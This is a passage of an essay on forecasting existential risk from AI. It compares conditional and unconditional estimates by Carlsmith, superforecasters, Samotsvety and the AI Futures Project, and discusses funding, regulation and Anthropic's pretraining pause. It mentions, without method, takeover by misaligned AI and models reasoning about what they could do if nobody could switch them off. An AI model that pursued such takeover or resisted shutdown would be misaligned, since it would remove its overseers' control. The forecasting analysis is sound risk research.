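The last question used almost the same words as the Future Fund's proposition, but with a deadline of 2200. In the first and fourth rows, the superforecasters thought APS systems were twice as likely as AGI by 2070, so the choice between the two can matter a lot.

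The superforecasters' estimate of catastrophe is six times higher on the conditional question, but assuming AGI can explain only part of the difference. If every catastrophe they foresaw by 2070 involved AGI, the probability of a catastrophe by 2070, given AGI by then, would be 1% divided by 40%, or 2.5%. It would be lower if some of those catastrophes involved weaker systems. Assuming AGI therefore raises the estimate to 2.5% at most, and something else must raise it by a further factor of at least 2.4 to reach 6%. This calculation is approximate because it treats the group's medians as one person's beliefs.

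The later deadline probably accounts for much of the remainder. Of the 40% probability of AGI by 2070, 28 percentage points fall after 2043. Systems built in that period would have less than three decades to cause a catastrophe before Carlsmith's 2070 deadline, but at least 130 years before the 2200 deadline.

The way Good Judgment asked its questions could also matter a lot. One superforecaster put the overall risk in Carlsmith's argument at 15%, although their answers to the six premises multiply to 0.4%. Another gave 5%, with answers that multiply to less than 0.01%. People this inconsistent might well give a higher number when asked about catastrophe in a single step. The superforecasters also gave only a 40% chance that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe, which the AGI question didn't ask them to judge separately. Good Judgment did not ask for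 the risk by 2070 given AGI. That question would have separated the effect of the deadline from the effect of the wording.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to isolating the effect of conditioning because it asked about extinction by 2100 both with and without the condition. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. Open Philanthropy later gave the institute a separate $75,000 prize for the results, which Schukraft called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

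The unconditional forecasts come from the tournament, where participants worked in teams and could earn rewards for accuracy. The conditional ones come from a survey held between November 2022 and February 2023. Hadshar (2023) notes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that survey participants did not collaborate or earn such rewards, and that OpenAI released ChatGPT during the survey. The table gives medians for the 78 superforecasters and for the AI experts, of whom 21 answered the first question and 23 the others. "Transformative AI" here means AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year.

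| Probability of human extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, unconditional | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

When the superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 rose to 1%, more than four times its original level. Conditioning alone could explain this increase, because in the same survey they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. If all of the risk depended on AGI arriving by then, assuming its arrival would multiply the risk by nearly eight, to 1.7%. The smaller increase to 1% is consistent with some of the risk coming from AGI that arrives after 2070 or from less capable AI.

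Other differences could still have affected the comparison. The tournament asked about AI causing extinction or reducing the population below 5,000, but the survey asked for the probability of human extinction given AGI, so some of the 1% may be for extinction from other causes. The size of the increase also depends on which sample is used. The survey's 1% is only about two and a half times the median for all the superforecasters in the tournament, which was 0.38%. Both figures leave out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, which Carlsmith counted.

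Changing the deadline from 2100 to 2200 tripled the superforecasters' conditional estimate. This supports the idea that much of the unexplained increase in Good Judgment's forecasts comes from its later deadline. The AI experts' estimate tripled when they assumed AGI, but the extra century raised it only from 6% to 7%.

These comparisons depend on timeline forecasts that were far from stable. Hadshar notes that about 38% of the superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only about 26% gave it at least an even chance by 2070. Their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.8%, yet their median for the same rate of economic growth by 2100 was 3%, although an event can't be less likely by a later date. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance. Dividing 0.225% by 13% gives 1.7%, while dividing it by 40% gives 0.6%. Asking directly for a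 conditional estimate avoids having to choose a divisor.

Timelines have since shortened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date for that agreement, assuming it happens, was 2047. Together these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047, compared with the tournament group's 13% by 2070. Part of the change comes from an easier definition of AGI, which covers only non-physical work and allows AI to cost five times as much as human labour. Even so, conditional and unconditional estimates have to move closer together as the probability of AGI by 2070 rises.

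## Which estimate suits which decision

How much the remaining gap matters depends on how someone uses the estimate. A funder choosing among several dangers needs an unconditional estimate, while people arguing about whether AGI would be safe do better with a conditional one. Neither is detailed enough for deciding when to act.

### Dividing money between AI, pandemics and nuclear war

A foundation that divides its money between AI, pandemics and nuclear war has to compare them on a common scale, such as the probability that each causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. Nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens already exist, so estimates of those risks don't depend on whether the threat will ever exist. The comparable figure for AI is Carlsmith's unconditional estimate of 5.1%, which accounts for the chance that advanced AI won't be feasible by 2070. If the foundation accepts that estimate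 and puts the risk from pandemics at 6%, pandemics are the larger danger. Using his 7.9%, which assumes that advanced AI will be feasible by then, would wrongly rank AI first.

When Carlsmith circulated his draft in 2021, a commenter asked him to add estimates of the total risk from AI and of existential risk from all sources. The commenter argued that without them, readers could not set priorities, and a narrow definition of misaligned AI could falsely reassure them by moving some dangers into another category. The commenter also thought that some people are more optimistic than others about everything, so the ratio between a person's estimates is easier to compare with other people's than the estimates themselves. Such a ratio means little if only one of the estimates is conditional.

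The scale also has to specify how bad the outcome is. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was roughly ten times as likely to cause extinction.

Timelines also affect how much risk reduction a funder gets for their money. Suppose a $10 million project would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2070, given AGI by then, from 12% to 11%. If AGI has a 65% chance of arriving by 2070, the project lowers the overall risk by 0.65 percentage points, from 7.8% to 7.15%. A pandemic project that costs the same and lowers the overall risk by 0.8 points is the better buy. The AI project would be better only if the chance of AGI by 2070 were above 80%.

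This calculation leaves out any good the AI project does after 2070. If AGI arrives in 2080 and the research is still useful, the project is worth more than 0.65 points. The calculation also assumes that the project helps equally whenever AGI arrives, which is unlikely if the research takes ten years to finish.

### Arguing about safety and writing rules

Rob Bensinger of MIRI told Carlsmith in 2021 that his 5% estimate looked far too low, because it meant being about 95% confident that no catastrophe would happen by 2070. Some of that confidence came from timelines, since Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that APS systems would not be feasible by then. But his numbers also imply about 92% confidence that there would be no catastrophe by 2070 even if APS systems were feasible, so removing timelines leaves nearly all of the confidence Bensinger objected to.

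When another commenter asked Bensinger for his own probability, he gave a conditional one. He defined a "science AGI" as a system that can match top human thinkers in at least two largely unrelated hard sciences, such as particle physics and organic chemistry. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 95% if the first such systems are about as opaque as the best AI of 2020 and nothing has already upended the world order. He thought both assumptions were likely to hold, but he had no unconditional probability that felt as stable.

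Bensinger's 95% is conditional on more than the arrival of AI, so it does not answer the contests' question. Someone who accepted the 95% but gave his two assumptions only an even chance of both being true would have to accept a risk of about 48% from science AGI, plus whatever risk remains if the assumptions fail. His version does identify something people can work on. Researchers could make the condition false by learning to understand what happens inside AI systems, and a critic who expects them to succeed can say so without disputing the 95%.

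A conditional estimate also suits a rule that would apply only once AGI exists, such as a law that forbids a company to deploy an AGI until outside inspectors approve it. If AGI never arrives, the law prevents no catastrophes and delays no products. The chance of arrival therefore scales the law's expected benefits and drawbacks equally, so it can't change which is larger. A legislator who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving should reach the same verdict on the law as one who thinks it has a 95% chance, if they agree about everything else. Timelines matter if the government has to hire and train inspectors in advance, because it pays for them whether or not AGI arrives.

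### Deciding when to spend and whether to delay

A funder that has settled on AI must still choose between projects that would help soon and projects that would help later. In a comment on the prize announcement by Beckstead and colleagues, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that a funder should split its money evenly if it thinks early and late arrival are equally likely and expects the same returns from preparing for either. If it raises its probability of early arrival to 51%, it should move 1% of its money, and each dollar moved does only slightly more good than before. With a ten-point change, it should move ten times as much money and each dollar moved gains roughly ten times as much, so the change matters about a hundred times as much as a one-point change. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, noted that the exact split depends on how quickly returns diminish.

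The funder could make that shift without changing its probability of AGI by 2070. To plan its spending, it needs to estimate, for each period, the probability that AGI arrives, the risk, and how far its money would reduce that risk.

Whether to delay AI depends on how quickly the risk falls as people get more time to prepare. Suppose a catastrophe is 20% likely if AGI arrives in 2030, and one percentage point less likely for each year it arrives later. A one-year delay then lowers the risk by one point, and a six-week delay lowers it by about 0.12 points. These numbers are invented, and nobody can recover the real ones from an estimate that averages over every arrival date up to 2070.

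David Johnston, another commenter on the announcement by Beckstead and colleagues, wanted the Future Fund to reward work on such questions, including how much the world would gain by delaying AGI for a few years. He thought the reasons behind a probability could matter more than its size. A 50% estimate from someone who has no idea what will happen gives no guidance about what to do, but the same estimate from someone who thinks MIRI has an even chance of being right about AI is a reason to try to lock down AI development until people know more.

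Anthropic recently chose to delay the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Amodei said the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security guarding it, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

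The pause probably delays dangerous AI by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues. Eli Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, is part of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the group's model gives a median delay of two to three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. At the invented rate above, three days would be worth less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The pause could still do more good than that if Anthropic uses the six weeks well.

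Lifland expects more from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic has committed to 14 days as an experiment, and Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland gives the following medians for each period, if companies kept to it throughout.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
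|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

None of these delays would noticeably change the probability that AGI arrives by 2070. They are worth having only if they lower the risk from AGI once it comes, and people disagree about how much time that takes. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

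### What neither estimate measures

Deciding whether to spend money on a risk requires an estimate of how much it costs to reduce, as well as how large it is. Michael Dickens raised this in a comment on the announcement by Beckstead and colleagues. He thought it would be very hard to persuade the Future Fund to lower its risk estimate from 15% to 1.5%, but much easier to change its estimate of the cost of solving alignment by a factor of ten. Either change would have the same effect on how much good each dollar does. He added that the scarce resource might be experienced grant-makers' time rather than money, in which case a tenfold change in the value of a dollar would have less than a tenfold effect.

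The forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament acted as though the size of a risk doesn't settle its priority. The superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Yet when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The one exception was a closing-survey question about dividing $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, where the superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second.

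The organisers suggested that the forecasters saw AI risk as underfunded compared with nuclear risk, which fits the exception well. But the superforecasters also thought AI was much more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, so some of them may simply have been funding what they saw as the larger existential risk.

Both forms of estimate also depend on how much safety work people will do, which the estimate itself can change. Dickens pointed out that the Future Fund and its prize were reducing the risk the Fund was asking about, in a remark Greg Colbourn quoted under the announcement by Beckstead and colleagues. A high estimate would draw more effort into safety and so turn out too high, while a reassuring one would do the reverse. Geoffrey Miller suggested asking for the risk if safety work continues at its current level. Colbourn had something similar in mind but conceded that if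 safety work made no progress at all, the question would amount to asking about AGI invented tomorrow. Joshua Blake doubted that such a prediction would be useful.

A funder can avoid some of this trouble by estimating the risk twice, once with its spending and once without, since it is paying for the difference. Amodei similarly objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

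The feedback also affects timelines. When a commenter asked whether the Future Fund's probabilities assumed that nobody would slow AI down for reasons such as safety, Beckstead replied that they were unconditional. If frightening estimates persuaded governments to delay AGI until after 2070, the probability of AGI by 2070 would fall because people believed alignment was difficult. Carlsmith could still multiply his credence about timelines by his credence about alignment difficulty, but a reader couldn't treat the timelines credence as a fact about technology alone.

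Guy Raveh reported that people elsewhere online thought it nonsensical to put a number on the Future Fund's conditional question, because its terms were so poorly defined and the uncertainty so great. Raveh himself thought that some systems would clearly count as AGI and some outcomes, such as extinction, would clearly count as doom, but that others, such as a seemingly eternal dictatorship, were ambiguous. This ambiguity is a greater problem for conditional estimates, which must define AGI as well as catastrophe. In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 and a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI given AGI by 2070. The second question covered catastrophes of any kind from AI, so the gap between the two estimates doesn't measure the effect of assuming AGI.

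### Whether the choice still matters in December 2026

Carlsmith's first premise may already be true, depending on whether today's AI meets his conditions for an APS system. On advanced capabilities, Amodei writes that AI is now passing human abilities "in domain after domain". Coding agents already do agentic planning. Strategic awareness is the hardest condition to check. Current models are about as good as a person at explaining what an AI could do with more computing power, or if nobody could switch it off, but it is less clear how much they use this knowledge when they plan.

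If today's systems count as APS systems, the 65% credence becomes 100%, and Carlsmith's conditional and unconditional estimates become the same. That doesn't necessarily make the risk 7.9%, because his credences for the later premises were about APS systems in general, and we would already know that some of them can be widely used without a catastrophe. Anyone worried about much stronger systems needs a more demanding condition, such as the arrival of AGI, which hasn't happened by the Future Fund's definition.

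Several forecasts now put something close to AGI only a few years away. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Their own most likely year was 2027, though their median dates were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts several times, mostly for narrower milestones:

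- **April 2026.** Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- **August 2026.** In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave medians for the same milestone of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.
- **November 2026.** Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI would probably be able to replace all of a company's human researchers at some point in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

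The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They rest largely on an estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. The estimate comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

These are the views of one small group, and they are changing quickly. In August, Lifland still gave a 10% chance that even coding would not be fully automated until after October 2070. This spring, the median superforecaster gave only an 80% chance of AGI by 2100. For a reader who shares that view, the unconditional estimate for 2070 would be at least a fifth lower than the conditional one.

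For someone who gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving by 2070, the unconditional risk is only a twentieth lower than the conditional risk. A conditional risk of 20% becomes an unconditional risk of 19%, compared with 13% for someone who gives AGI a 65% chance. The date of arrival can matter far more. Two forecasters might both be 95% sure of AGI by 2070 and both think it would bring a 0.5% chance of catastrophe in each year after it arrives. If one expects it in 2028 and the other in 2060, the first counts about 42 years of risk by 2070 and the second about 10.

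| Expected arrival | Catastrophe by 2070, given AGI | Unconditional estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 19.0% | 18.0% |
| 2060 | 4.9% | 4.6% |

The forecasters agree about how dangerous AGI is, but one expects it to arrive 42 years before 2070 and the other ten years before. If the question covered the first 42 years after AGI arrives, both would answer 19%.
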